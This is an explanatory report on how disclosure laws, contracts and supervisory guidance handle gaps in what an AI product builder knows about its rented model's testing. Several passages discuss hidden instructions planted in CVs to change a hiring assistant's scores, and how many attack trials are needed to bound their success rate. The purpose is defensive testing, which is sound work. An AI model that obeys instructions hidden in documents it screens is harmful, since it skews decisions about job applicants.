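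A contractor also has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens safeguards or reduces performance or truthfulness, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. Most of these changes would come from the model provider, which might not announce them. The March draft started the seven days when the contractor identified the change. Hollin should check that its own contract does the same, because otherwise it could miss the deadline before it knew about the change. If it plans to rely on the trade-secret exemption, it should also check that the contract includes it.

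Besides relying on these reports, the government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of the model at any time. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause combines notice of a model change with access to the replacement, so that the buyer can test it. The March draft had called for reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a new major version and 15 with a minor one before the old model became unavailable.

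Hollin can't easily prepare for all of those tests, because a vendor can't show that its product meets an unclear criterion. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

If the government terminates a contract for cause, the final clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order's value. On a $200,000 order, Hollin would lose the contract and owe at most $50,000 for decommissioning.

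### Health software: an entry for every missing fact

A company that makes hospital record software may use another company's model to build a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the United States, the federal health IT office, ONC, certifies record software, and many hospitals need certified software to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. One certification criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), requires the software to show where such a tool came from and how well it works.

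The criterion calls these facts "source attributes". ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists them in two groups, one for tools based on published medical evidence and one for predictive tools. A 2024 ONC guide defines a predictive tool as technology that supports decisions using relationships derived from training or example data. Language models will probably count if the maker of certified software supplies them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability*.

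*HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, lists attributes such as the tool's output, its intended use, the uses its developer advises against, and descriptions of the training and test data. The software must present them in plain language. For a predictive tool, the regulation also requires information on how the developer tried to make the tool fair, whether anyone tested it on data from elsewhere, how accurate and fair it was in those tests, and when the developer will test it again. Software makers had to provide all this by 31 December 2024.

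ONC's *Decision support interventions* requires the maker of certified record software to include the source attributes for any predictive tool it supplies as part of that product, whoever developed the tool. This duty doesn't cover a tool that a hospital buys separately and connects to its record system, because the record software's maker didn't supply it. The software must let selected users record, change and read source attributes, and ONC (2024) lets the hospital choose those users.

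For certain attributes, mainly those on external testing and its results, the software must indicate when the information is not available for review. If a model provider has never had its model tested on outside patient data, or won't share the results, a doctor who opens the description should see that noted there, and the product can remain certified. This option doesn't cover every attribute, and the maker must still describe its tool's intended use and known limitations.

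The requirement may not last, because in December 2025 the health department proposed removing the source attributes from the criterion as part of a broad reduction in certification requirements. A software maker must keep supplying the attributes until a final rule removing them takes effect. Anyone preparing a disclosure should first check the current text of 170.315(b)(11).

#### Medical devices

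Some clinical tools are also medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews for safety and effectiveness. Its guidance on off-the-shelf software, last revised in 2023, covers generally available components whose development the device maker does not fully control, which seems to include rented general-purpose models. The device maker remains responsible for the continued safety and performance of the whole device, including its off-the-shelf components.

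For higher-risk devices, the FDA wants assurance that the supplier developed its software properly, and recommends that the device maker audit the supplier. If no audit is possible and the remaining risk is too high, the software may be unsuitable for the device. Few makers of small medical products could persuade a leading model provider to allow an audit. This guidance could therefore rule out, for high-risk uses, models that a hospital might reasonably use for paperwork.

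### Banks: test the product in use

Bank supervisors have dealt with secretive suppliers for much longer, because banks were buying credit-scoring and pricing models well before they bought language models. Their guidance uses the term "model risk" for the harm that follows when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. The guidance applies to the bank, but the bank will pass many of the questions on to its vendor. A bank that recruits with Hollin's assistant might treat the applicant scores as the output of a model and send Hollin the same questionnaire it sends to a credit-scoring company.

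Many US banks built their procedures on SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Under it, banks were to apply the same principles to bought-in models as to their own. Vendors were to supply evidence of how they had developed the product, test results showing that it worked as expected, and a clear statement of its limitations. If a vendor did not reveal its code or the details of how its model worked, the bank might have to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds). The bank was also to monitor the results from its own use of the product.

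If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until they were fixed. Supervisors wrote this guidance for statistical models, long before banks could rent a general-purpose language model, and their approach to generative AI is still developing. A vendor should therefore ask which guidance the bank's current policy follows.

The principles in the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. Such a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standard. It should also check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the product and compare the model's output with actual outcomes. If a model falls short, the bank can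 restrict its use.

Hollin could meet much of this without the model provider's help. The bank could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. After a year it could check whether high-scoring recruits had performed better than other recruits, although it would not know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Neither test would show how the model behaves without its safeguards, but the bank may not need to know that for a hiring tool.

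### Leave it blank, test more, or don't buy

The health rule lets a software maker mark certain facts as unavailable. Bank guidance calls for more testing by the firm that uses the model, and for restrictions if the results are poor. Federal agencies and device makers may have to reject a model they can't assess. These approaches can overlap. GSA's clause, for example, combines paperwork with government testing and a right to suspend.

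#### A visible blank

Marking a field as unavailable takes almost no effort, so even a firm as small as Hollin can do it for every product. It also stops the firm from presenting a guess as a fact. US securities rules similarly let a company omit information it can't reasonably obtain if it explains why.

A blank may also put some pressure on the model provider. If buyers treat missing results as a bad sign, a provider with good results has a reason to publish them. This only works if buyers notice the blank and can choose another product, and a doctor in the middle of a shift may never open the description.

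An entry of "Not available" doesn't make the product any safer. It could mean that nobody ran the test, that the model provider ran it and kept the result private, or that the product builder never asked. A careful builder will say which of these applies. Otherwise a firm that spent weeks seeking an answer looks the same as one that did nothing, and the rule gives builders little reason to try.

#### More testing

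Testing the actual product provides the missing evidence. It is the best response when the question is about something the builder can observe, such as how the assistant scores matched CVs.

The cost rises quickly when failures are rare. Suppose Hollin wants to be 95% confident that hidden instructions in a CV succeed less often than some rate p. If it runs n independent attacks that represent those it expects, and none succeeds, it needs

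(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Hollin would need about 3,000 attacks without a single success to rule out a success rate of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000. A new attack technique or a model update could make the result irrelevant, and after an update Hollin would have to start again.

A large bank can absorb that cost more easily than a company with 40 employees. Many builders may also repeat a test that the model provider has already run. Builders cannot answer some questions, such as what the model can do without its safeguards, however much they spend.

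#### Refusing to buy

Refusal is the only one of the three that keeps an unassessed model out of use. It can also change a supplier's behaviour, but only if the buyer matters to the supplier. A model provider might publish an extra test to keep the federal government as a customer. Hollin doesn't have that leverage, and it would lose its only product if it refused.

Refusing a model can also backfire because there are so few leading providers that the alternative may have better documentation but weaker safeguards. Buyers that reward longer documentation may also get more pages without more informative tests. The case for refusing is strongest where a failure could kill someone and no test available to the buyer could rule that failure out, which is roughly the threshold in the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software.

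Restricting how a product is used is often better than rejecting it. A bank that has not yet seen adequate bias tests could let recruiters read Hollin's summaries but switch off the scores. It could turn the scores on after its own trial with matched CVs, and record the model provider's unpublished results as unavailable.

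## How laws limit the duty to what is known or reasonably available

Hollin can't report a test result it has never seen, and a law that demanded one would encourage it to guess. Most disclosure laws avoid this with a limiting clause, which confines the duty to information the firm knows, has received or can reasonably obtain. The clause's wording determines whether Hollin can leave an item blank without asking anyone or must first write to the model provider and report its reply.

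### What each clause excuses

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires a developer to describe the categories of data used to train its system "to the extent known". Hollin knows only what the model provider has published about the model's training data, so if the provider has published nothing, Hollin can omit that data from its description. The Act does not define "known", but its definition of a material update covers what a developer "reasonably should know". Legislators didn't use that wording for training data, which suggests that Hollin has no duty to investigate. However, another provision refers to "actual knowledge", so a court might decide that "known" on its own covers more than actual knowledge.

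The same word limits Hollin's duty to describe its product's limitations and risks. The EU AI Act is stricter, since it requires instructions for use to cover foreseeable risks as well as known ones. A foreseeable risk remains foreseeable even if Hollin chooses not to read the system card.

Colorado law requires even less of the employer. When a rejected applicant requests details of the system and the data it used, the employer must supply them only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". If Hollin sends nothing, the employer has nothing to pass on, and the attorney general would have to pursue Hollin instead. Even then, the employer must describe the decision and the system's role in it.

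These two clauses work badly together because Hollin passes on what it knows and the employer passes on what it receives, but neither has to ask the company that ran the tests.

Under Colorado law, Hollin must tell the employer if it withholds information that the employer needs for its notices to applicants, and an employer must tell an applicant if it withholds a trade secret from them. These duties cover only information that a firm has. A builder that obtained a confidential test report and withheld it might therefore have to give notice, while a builder that never asked for the report would not.

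California's privacy regulations come closer to requiring a supplier to share the information it has. A business that supplies automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must give its customer the facts "available to the business" that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed the regulations in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, but the requirements specific to automated decisions start a year later.

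"Available" could mean only facts that Hollin already has, or also facts it could get by asking. A separate provision covers service providers, which process personal data on a customer's behalf. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2025), the agency reworded that provision during drafting to refer to information or facts in the service provider's possession. The different wording gives some support to the wider reading of "available", but Hollin shouldn't count on either reading.

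Many hiring tools will fall outside the Californian duty. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says that a decision counts as significant in California only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. The assistant is probably not covered if a recruiter reads every CV and uses Hollin's score as one consideration, but it is covered if an employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below 40. California also requires suppliers to provide certain facts for risk assessments. The law firm overlooks this when it writes that developers have no duties in California like those in Colorado, though it is right about general documentation.

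The phrase "without undue cost or effort" comes from accounting. The International Sustainability Standards Board uses it in IFRS S1, its general standard for sustainability reports. A company weighs the cost of getting information against its value to the report's readers. A company could hardly call the cost of emailing a supplier undue, but the cost of commissioning a laboratory to repeat the supplier's work might be.

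| Limiting words | Where they appear | What the firm can leave out | Does it have to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Colorado, on training data | Whatever it doesn't know | Probably not |
| Received from the developer | Colorado, on the employer's answer to an applicant | Whatever the developer didn't send | No |
| Available to the business | California, on facts for a customer's risk assessment | Facts it can't get at | Unclear |
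| Reasonably available | US securities filings | Facts that take unreasonable effort to get, or that only an unaffiliated outsider has | Yes, if it relies on the outsider |
| Without undue cost or effort | International sustainability reports | Facts that cost more to get than they are worth to readers | Usually |

### The securities rules, step by step

US securities law has the most complete version of the "reasonably available" limit. A company that sells shares or bonds to the public must file forms with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and some of the facts those forms require are held by others. Rule 409, titled *Information unknown or not reasonably available*, has dealt with this problem since the 1940s for the statements that companies file before they sell new securities. Rule 12b-21 applies almost the same words to annual and other regular reports.

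A company that wants to omit something has to go through four steps.

1. Confirm that the form requires the item and that the company doesn't know it.
2. Find a ground for treating the item as not reasonably available. Either getting it could take unreasonable effort or expense, or it "rests peculiarly within the knowledge" of someone who is not affiliated with the company.
3. Provide whatever the company has, or can get without unreasonable effort, and name the sources.
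4. Explain the gap. A company that relies on effort or expense must show that it would be unreasonable. A company that relies on an outsider must state that it has no affiliation with the outsider and report the result of a request for the information.

These rules are much stronger than Colorado's "to the extent known" standard because a company can't blame an outsider for a gap unless it has asked for the missing information, and it must report the result of that request.

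Rule 409 and Rule 12b-21 differ by one word. Rule 409 applies where obtaining the information "could" involve unreasonable effort, while Rule 12b-21, in the 2014 Code of Federal Regulations, applies where it "would". "Would" is the better choice for a contract or new law that borrows this language, because almost any inquiry could turn out to be expensive.

A neighbouring provision, Rule 12b-20, requires a company to add any material information necessary to keep its required statements from being misleading. A company that reports a favourable test result therefore has to include what it knows about the test's limits.

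### Do the rules suit a model provider's tests?

Hollin is a small private company, so these rules don't apply to it, but they could still serve as a template for AI disclosures. Suppose the employer in Munich uses a questionnaire based on Rule 409, which includes a question about how often hidden instructions in German documents succeed against the underlying model. The system card gives a single figure for all languages.

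Hollin reports the overall figure and names the card, its date and the model version. It then asks the model provider for the German figure. If the provider declines, Hollin reports this and states that it has no affiliation with the provider. Readers learn much more from this than from an empty field.

But Hollin can also hide instructions in German CVs and run them through its own product. The provider's German result may be peculiarly within the provider's knowledge, but Hollin can find out for itself how its product handles those CVs, which is what matters to the employer. Under a sensible reading of the rule, Hollin would be excused from reporting the provider's figure but still expected to run an affordable test of its own. The excuse is strongest for tests that need something Hollin can't buy, such as a version of the model without safeguards.

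The rules fit the AI supply chain less well when a builder gets its model through a host. Hollin's only contract is with the host, so it would naturally ask the host. But Rule 409 requires the filer to report that it asked the person who has the information, which here is the model provider. A builder that asked only the host could not properly claim the excuse unless the host had forwarded the question.

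The rules also depend on the filer knowing what is missing. A securities form lists its items, so a company can see which ones it can't complete. No such list exists for a model provider's internal safety tests. Hollin can report that it failed to get a German result because it thought to ask for one, but it wouldn't know to report the absence of a test it had never heard of. A provider that answers every question truthfully may still leave out the most important result. Asking whether the provider knows of any other result relevant to recruitment would help a little.

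In securities law, two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. A subsidiary of the company that trained the model therefore couldn't claim that the test results belonged to an outsider, and neither could a product team inside that company. This seems right, since the parent company could tell its staff to share the results.

### What happened when companies had to ask their suppliers

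Rule 409 deals with a company and one outsider, while the SEC's conflict minerals rule has required reasonable inquiry along whole supply chains for more than a decade. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies report on their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, because armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were profiting from the trade. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

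#### The inquiry

A company must first decide whether it needs any of the four minerals to make its products or make them work. The rule has no exemption for very small amounts, as the D.C. Circuit (2014) noted. If the company needs any of them, it must conduct a "reasonable country of origin inquiry" to find out whether they came from the DRC or an adjoining country. According to an SEC fact sheet, the company must design the inquiry reasonably and act in good faith.

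The SEC did not define "reasonable". IAS Plus' *SEC issues final rule on conflict minerals* explains that a company can rely on "reasonably reliable representations" from its direct suppliers or from the facility that processed the mineral, provided it has reason to believe them after considering any warning signs. According to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Do I need information from all my suppliers*, a company can finish its inquiry without a reply from every supplier if nothing suggests that the remaining minerals came from the region.

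If the inquiry gives the company reason to believe that its minerals may have come from the region and may not be scrap or recycled, it must carry out due diligence on their source and on everyone who handled them, and file a fuller report. The SEC expected many companies to fail at first. As it explained in the Federal Register (2012), for two years a company could call its products "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the independent audit, as long as it still did the due diligence and described its efforts. Smaller companies had four years.

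#### The results

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 67% of the companies that did due diligence for their 2015 filings could not confirm where their minerals came from (GAO, 2016). GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) put the share at 44% for 2020, and GAO later estimated 53% for 2022. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last report that Congress had ordered, put it at 62%, based on a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023.

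| Year of filing | Couldn't tell after the first inquiry | Couldn't tell after due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42% | 67% |
| 2020 | 29% | 44% |
| 2022 | 41% | 53% |
| 2023 | 33% | 62% |

The figures can be off by as much as ten percentage points, so small changes between years mean little. The one clear improvement came early, when the share of companies that couldn't tell after the first inquiry fell from 67% in 2014, the first year, to 42% in 2015. Since then it has moved up and down without much of a trend. The share is higher after due diligence, probably because companies want stronger evidence for a final answer than for a preliminary one.

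Hollin would recognise the reasons. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, 42% reported that some suppliers hadn't replied. Some distributors refused to complete the survey because they were not the manufacturer, and a host might tell Hollin the same. Other suppliers sent information about their whole product range, so the customer couldn't tell which parts applied to its own purchases. Because smelters regarded the origin of their minerals as commercially sensitive, some audit programmes told customers only whether a smelter's sources were high-risk or low-risk, without naming the countries.

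GAO called smelters and refiners a "choke point" because there are few of them and most of the world's supply passes through them. One audit of a smelter can therefore serve thousands of companies downstream. The leading model providers are in a similar position, so an outside evaluator's tests of their models could serve many product builders. Hollin's task is easier than an electronics company's in one respect, because an electronics company may have about 1,000 suppliers over many tiers, while Hollin has one model and can usually name the company that trained it. It is harder in another respect, because the origin of gold doesn't change after it is mined, but a provider can update its model at any time.

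#### Was it worth the trouble?

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC, and it associated the rule with a spread of violence around small gold mines. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. People GAO interviewed did credit the rule with better tracking of minerals. A disclosure rule can therefore produce more information without achieving what legislators wanted from it.

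On 2 June 2026, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), asked President Trump to end the requirements, or at least to revise or waive them. They cited a 2015 estimate that put the burden on companies at $709 million and six million staff hours. They also argued that many firms had avoided the region altogether instead of tracing what they bought there. Similarly, a builder that has to document every AI model may drop a small developer's model because it has little documentation, even if the model is safe.

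Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) explains that since 2017 SEC staff have not recommended enforcement against companies that skip the due diligence and the fuller report. Companies must still make the first inquiry and file a short account of it.

#### The label that a court struck down

The original rule also required companies to describe a product as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" if due diligence did not clear it. According to Arnold & Porter's *DC Circuit Reaffirms Its Decision on SEC’s Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015), a federal appeals court held in April 2014 that this requirement violated the First Amendment, which limits what the government can make people say as well as what it can forbid. The court confirmed its decision in August 2015. It also found that the phrase did not materially advance the government's interest in reducing the conflict,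 according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DC Circuit Reaffirms that Disclosure Requirement Violates First Amendment*. The court left the rest of the rule in place.

One judge, Srinivasan, disagreed in *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. He argued that companies make many kinds of disclosures about their products for investors, and that requiring them to report the country of origin raises no real free-speech problem.

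A US legislature that wants product builders to report gaps therefore takes less legal risk if it asks for facts about the inquiry, such as whom the builder asked and what answer it got. A compulsory label such as "not found to be safe" would invite the same challenge. It would also be a poor description, since Hollin's failure to get a test result is not evidence that the model failed the test.

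### Why a firm might prefer not to ask

A firm that asks may learn something it then has to disclose. For example, if Hollin learns that the model marks down CVs with gaps in employment, Colorado requires it to tell employers about that limitation, but it has nothing to report if it never finds out.

Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a proper request to the model provider costs Hollin $5,000 in staff time and legal advice. There is a 10% chance that the answer reveals a defect, and disclosing the defect would cost Hollin $200,000 in lost sales. On average, asking costs

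$5,000 + 0.10 × $200,000 = $25,000

Now suppose that the law requires Hollin to ask, and that a regulator catches one in five firms that don't. If the penalty is F, not asking costs F/5 on average. Asking is the cheaper choice only if

F/5 > $25,000, which gives F > $125,000

That is a heavy penalty for failing to send a letter, especially for a small company. If the law covers only what the firm knows, a firm that doesn't ask may face no penalty, because it has broken no rule. Even if the law clearly required firms to ask, Colorado's 60 days to fix most violations would weaken the deterrent.

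Changing the limiting clause could do more than raising the fine. Under Rule 409, a company that omits information because an outsider holds it has to report the result of its request for that information. If it didn't ask, the gap is visible in the filing. The chance of detection rises from 20% to nearly 100%, and the penalty needed to deter this falls from $125,000 to a little over $25,000. Hollin could lie about having asked, but the model provider could easily disprove it.

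It also matters which costs the law lets a firm count. The $5,000 is the cost of obtaining the information, and the other $20,000 is the expected cost of revealing it. Rule 409 excuses unreasonable expense in "the obtaining thereof", so it does not excuse a company that could obtain a fact cheaply but would lose customers by publishing it. A law that excused "undue cost" without specifying which costs count might let firms include those lost customers and argue that bad news was too expensive to find.

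According to the National Law Review, the SEC's proposed conflict minerals rule would have required due diligence from any company that couldn't rule out the DRC as the source of its minerals. The final rule requires it only when a company knows, or has reason to believe, that its minerals may have come from the region. A company that learns less may therefore have less to do, although it still can't ignore warning signs.

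Most companies did not take advantage of this. In 2023 an estimated 94% of filers carried out due diligence, although SEC staff had stopped pressing for it six years earlier and only 47% of filers had concluded that their minerals might come from the region. One industry representative told GAO that companies kept reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business. A large employer could have the same effect on Hollin by insisting on seeing its correspondence with the model provider.

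In 2023, 15% of the companies that did due diligence could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them reported that the minerals had not. This result is hard to interpret because clean supply chains may be easier to trace, and companies may also have stopped looking or changed suppliers when early answers suggested a link to armed groups.

The calculation for Hollin leaves out a good deal. The most serious omission is the harm to applicants whom a defective product rejects, since Hollin doesn't bear that cost unless somebody sues or a customer leaves. It also ignores what Hollin gains from finding the defect first. If an undiscovered defect has a 50% chance of becoming public anyway and would then cost Hollin $300,000, early discovery could save an average of

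0.10 × 0.50 × $300,000 = $15,000

provided that Hollin can fix the defect in time. Asking would then have a net cost of $10,000, and with one firm in five caught, a penalty above $50,000 would be enough.

The $200,000 is uncertain too. Every product that uses the same model may have the same defect, so customers have less reason to leave Hollin if its competitors also have to disclose it. If only Hollin asks, it bears the loss alone. A small firm may also fear a single $200,000 loss more than the average suggests, because it might not survive one. The sum also covers only one request, and each model update may call for another.

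### Available is not the same as verifiable

Suppose Hollin does ask, and the model provider sends a two-page summary of an unpublished test. The information is now available to Hollin, but Hollin can't check it. Limiting clauses excuse a firm that lacks information, but most don't cover a firm that has information it can't confirm.

| | Hollin can check it | Hollin can't check it |
|---|---|---|
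| **Hollin has it** | The model's published score on a public bias benchmark | The published conclusions of a review of the training data |
| **Hollin doesn't have it yet** | How often hidden German text changes the assistant's scores | Unpublished results for a version without safeguards |

A firm that confuses what is known with what is reasonably available may leave out a published finding because it can't reproduce the result, even though the finding is plainly available. It may also treat a number as established because it appears in an official document.

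Securities law deals with unverified information in several ways. Rule 409 requires the company to name its sources, so readers can judge the information for themselves. The conflict-minerals rule goes further and requires a company to have a reason to believe what its suppliers tell it. Rule 7a-22, which covers certain bond filings, is more lenient and lets a filer disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of information from unaffiliated outsiders. If something remains unknown after a reasonable investigation, the filer must describe the investigation.

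Reasonable arguments support letting product builders leave out what they can't verify. An employer may give a claim more weight when Hollin repeats it, even though Hollin has added no evidence. Model providers choose which results to publish and have an interest in looking safe. A small firm may not be able to recognise a badly designed test. A disclosure full of claims that nobody downstream has checked could also distract readers from the few Hollin has checked. Cobbe and colleagues' warning about firms that pretend to give assurances applies here.

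Much of the important safety information is impossible for a builder to verify. Hollin, for example, will never be able to confirm what the model can do without its safeguards or what the provider found in the training records. If the law excused builders from disclosing anything they couldn't verify, they could leave out the most serious findings and keep the benchmark scores. They would also have an incentive to label bad findings unverifiable.

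Bad news also deserves different treatment because a model provider has an obvious motive to exaggerate a model's safety but little motive to invent a weakness. If the provider reports that hidden instructions sometimes succeed, Hollin has good grounds to believe it without repeating the test. An unnecessary warning may lead an employer to waste an afternoon on extra checks, but without a necessary one, the employer may reject qualified people for months.

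The better rule would therefore require Hollin to pass on relevant weaknesses that the provider has reported, whether or not Hollin can verify them, and to name the provider as the source. Hollin should have more freedom to leave out favourable claims, but it should have a reason to believe any that it uses, as a company must when it relies on a supplier's word about minerals. If the provider's claim contradicted Hollin's own test results, Hollin would have to treat that as a warning sign and investigate before repeating the claim.

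## Identifying the model and collecting what its provider publishes

Hollin can't say that a test result is unavailable until it has looked for it, and to look properly it needs to know exactly which model its assistant runs on. A product's name may not indicate which model it uses, and a provider may sell several versions under one name, each with different test results. Once Hollin has identified the version, it can collect what the provider has published, add whatever the law entitles a product builder to receive, and write down what is still missing.

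### A product that did not name its model

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found out within hours. The developer routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that shows the messages passing through it, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor quickly blocked such interception but confirmed the connection. Its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving out the base model had been a mistake.

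The supply chain was much like Hollin's. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot and Cursor knew which model it was, but Cursor's customers did not, so any who wanted to read the base model's safety tests before buying would not have known whose tests to look for.

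Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it. Cursor compared candidates on coding knowledge, how well they tracked a program's state, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently each would run.

Even with the name, a customer would know only part of what matters. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor's own training accounted for the rest, so

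C_mod / C_orig = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

That is nine times the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines. On these figures, Cursor would count in the EU as the provider of a modified model and would have to document its changes. Moonshot's safety results for Kimi K2.5 would also be weak evidence about Composer 2, because that much further training can change how a model behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Anyone buying a product built on another company's model should therefore ask for the model's name and how much the seller has changed it.

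Hollin has not retrained its model, so the provider's results apply to it more directly.

### Tracing an open model's ancestry

A builder may download an open-weight model that several people have altered since its original release. Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million. Uploaders fill in the descriptions by hand and often leave fields empty.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on the site. More than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were blank. The method of reuse is how someone made a model from its parent, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model.

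The researchers tried to predict the missing entries from files that come with each model. Software needs a configuration file to load most models, and this file lists settings such as the number of layers. People who adapt a model tend to change the list in predictable ways, often dropping general settings such as "temperature" and adding ones for a particular task. The researchers trained classifiers on the names of the settings combined with the tags on the model's page. The classifiers identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time.

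Adding the predicted entries more than quadrupled the number of lineage chains that the researchers could trace by method of reuse, from 31,795 to 131,788. The study's abstract gives the increase as 75.9%, but that is the new chains' share of the final total. Fine-tuning turned out to be much more common than it had appeared from the labels. This matters for safety disclosures because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. A builder that mistakes a fine-tuned model for a compressed copy of the original may quote safety results that no longer hold.

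The method would not have revealed Composer 2's parent model, because it needs a repository to examine and only adds detail to parent-child links already on record. Its output is also a prediction, so a builder that relies on it should record the entry as inferred and, if the answer matters, ask the uploader.

### Finding the version behind a host

Hollin has no configuration file to inspect because it rents its model. It can still establish the version in five steps.

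1. Copy the exact model identifier from the requests that the product sends. A sales page or contract may give only the name of a model family.
2. Check whether the identifier refers to one fixed version or is an alias that the host can redirect to a newer one. If it is an alias, switch to a fixed identifier where the host offers one.
3. Match the identifier to the provider's own name and release date for the model, then check that the system card covers that version.
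4. Ask the host in writing whether it adds instructions or filters, and whether it compresses the model. Compression usually means storing the weights with less numerical precision, which saves memory but can change the output.
5. Record the date, and repeat the exercise whenever the host or provider announces a change.

A builder can get the third step wrong by quoting a result for a closely related model. For example, if it uses Anthropic's Fable but quotes a refusal rate for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, it would be describing a different product from the one it has.

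The host's answers to these questions are unverified claims, but a builder can run tests to check whether the host really serves the model it names.

### What the EU sends to builders and what it sends to regulators

The AI Act divides a model provider's documentation between two audiences. One is product builders, which the Act calls downstream providers. Under Article 53(1)(b), the model provider must give them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the general origin of its training data.

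Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to keep the documentation listed in Annex XI and give it to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. For models with systemic risk, this includes the provider's evaluation strategies and results, and its measures for adversarial testing (red-teaming). Annex XII has no equivalent. The Act therefore requires the provider to record the safety tests that Hollin's customers ask about, but doesn't require it to give Hollin a copy.

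These duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before Hollin's own high-risk duties start. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both lists unless the model has systemic risk.

#### The Model Documentation Form

Most of the practical detail is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that follows the code can use it to show compliance. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, where checkboxes show whether each item is for product builders, national authorities or the AI Office.

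| Subject | What product builders receive | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider's legal name, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier models it derives from | Evidence that the model is authentic |
| Design | General architecture, size range, types of input and output and their limits | Exact size, reasons for the main design choices |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable or unsuitable types of product, technical requirements | Nothing further |
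| Data | Types of data, broad sources, general account of how the provider processed it | How the provider obtained it, how much there was, measures to find bias and unsuitable sources |
| Training | Nothing | Methods, reasons for them, computing power, energy |

Two of the items left out of what Hollin receives matter particularly to it. Evidence that the model is authentic, such as its digital fingerprint or the web address from which the provider serves it, would help Hollin confirm what its host is selling. Information about the measures used to find bias in the training data is relevant to any product that scores people.

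The form has no field for evaluation results, even in the regulators' columns. The code covers evaluation results in its separate chapter on safety and security, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

Signatories are supposed to make the items in the middle column available to builders such as Hollin without being asked. They must also publish contact details for requests and, on request, provide further information that a builder needs to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product and to comply with the Act. They have 14 days to answer, barring exceptional circumstances, and may protect trade secrets. A builder must keep any confidential information it receives confidential, so it can't always publish the answer it gets.

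Hollin should still count as a downstream provider even though it has no contract with the model provider. The European Commission's code defines downstream providers as companies that intend to integrate the model into their AI systems, and it doesn't require them to have bought the model directly from the provider.

Signatories also have to keep the documentation up to date and keep each old version until ten years after the model's release. If Hollin loses its record of what the provider said about an earlier version, the provider should still have it.

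A national authority assessing a high-risk system built on another company's model can ask the AI Office to obtain documentation from the model provider if it strictly needs that information for the assessment. An authority investigating Hollin's assistant could then compare Hollin's technical file with material that Hollin has never seen. Hollin should therefore avoid filling gaps in the file with assumptions about how the provider trained or tested the model.

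### Is the builder's list enough for a hiring system?

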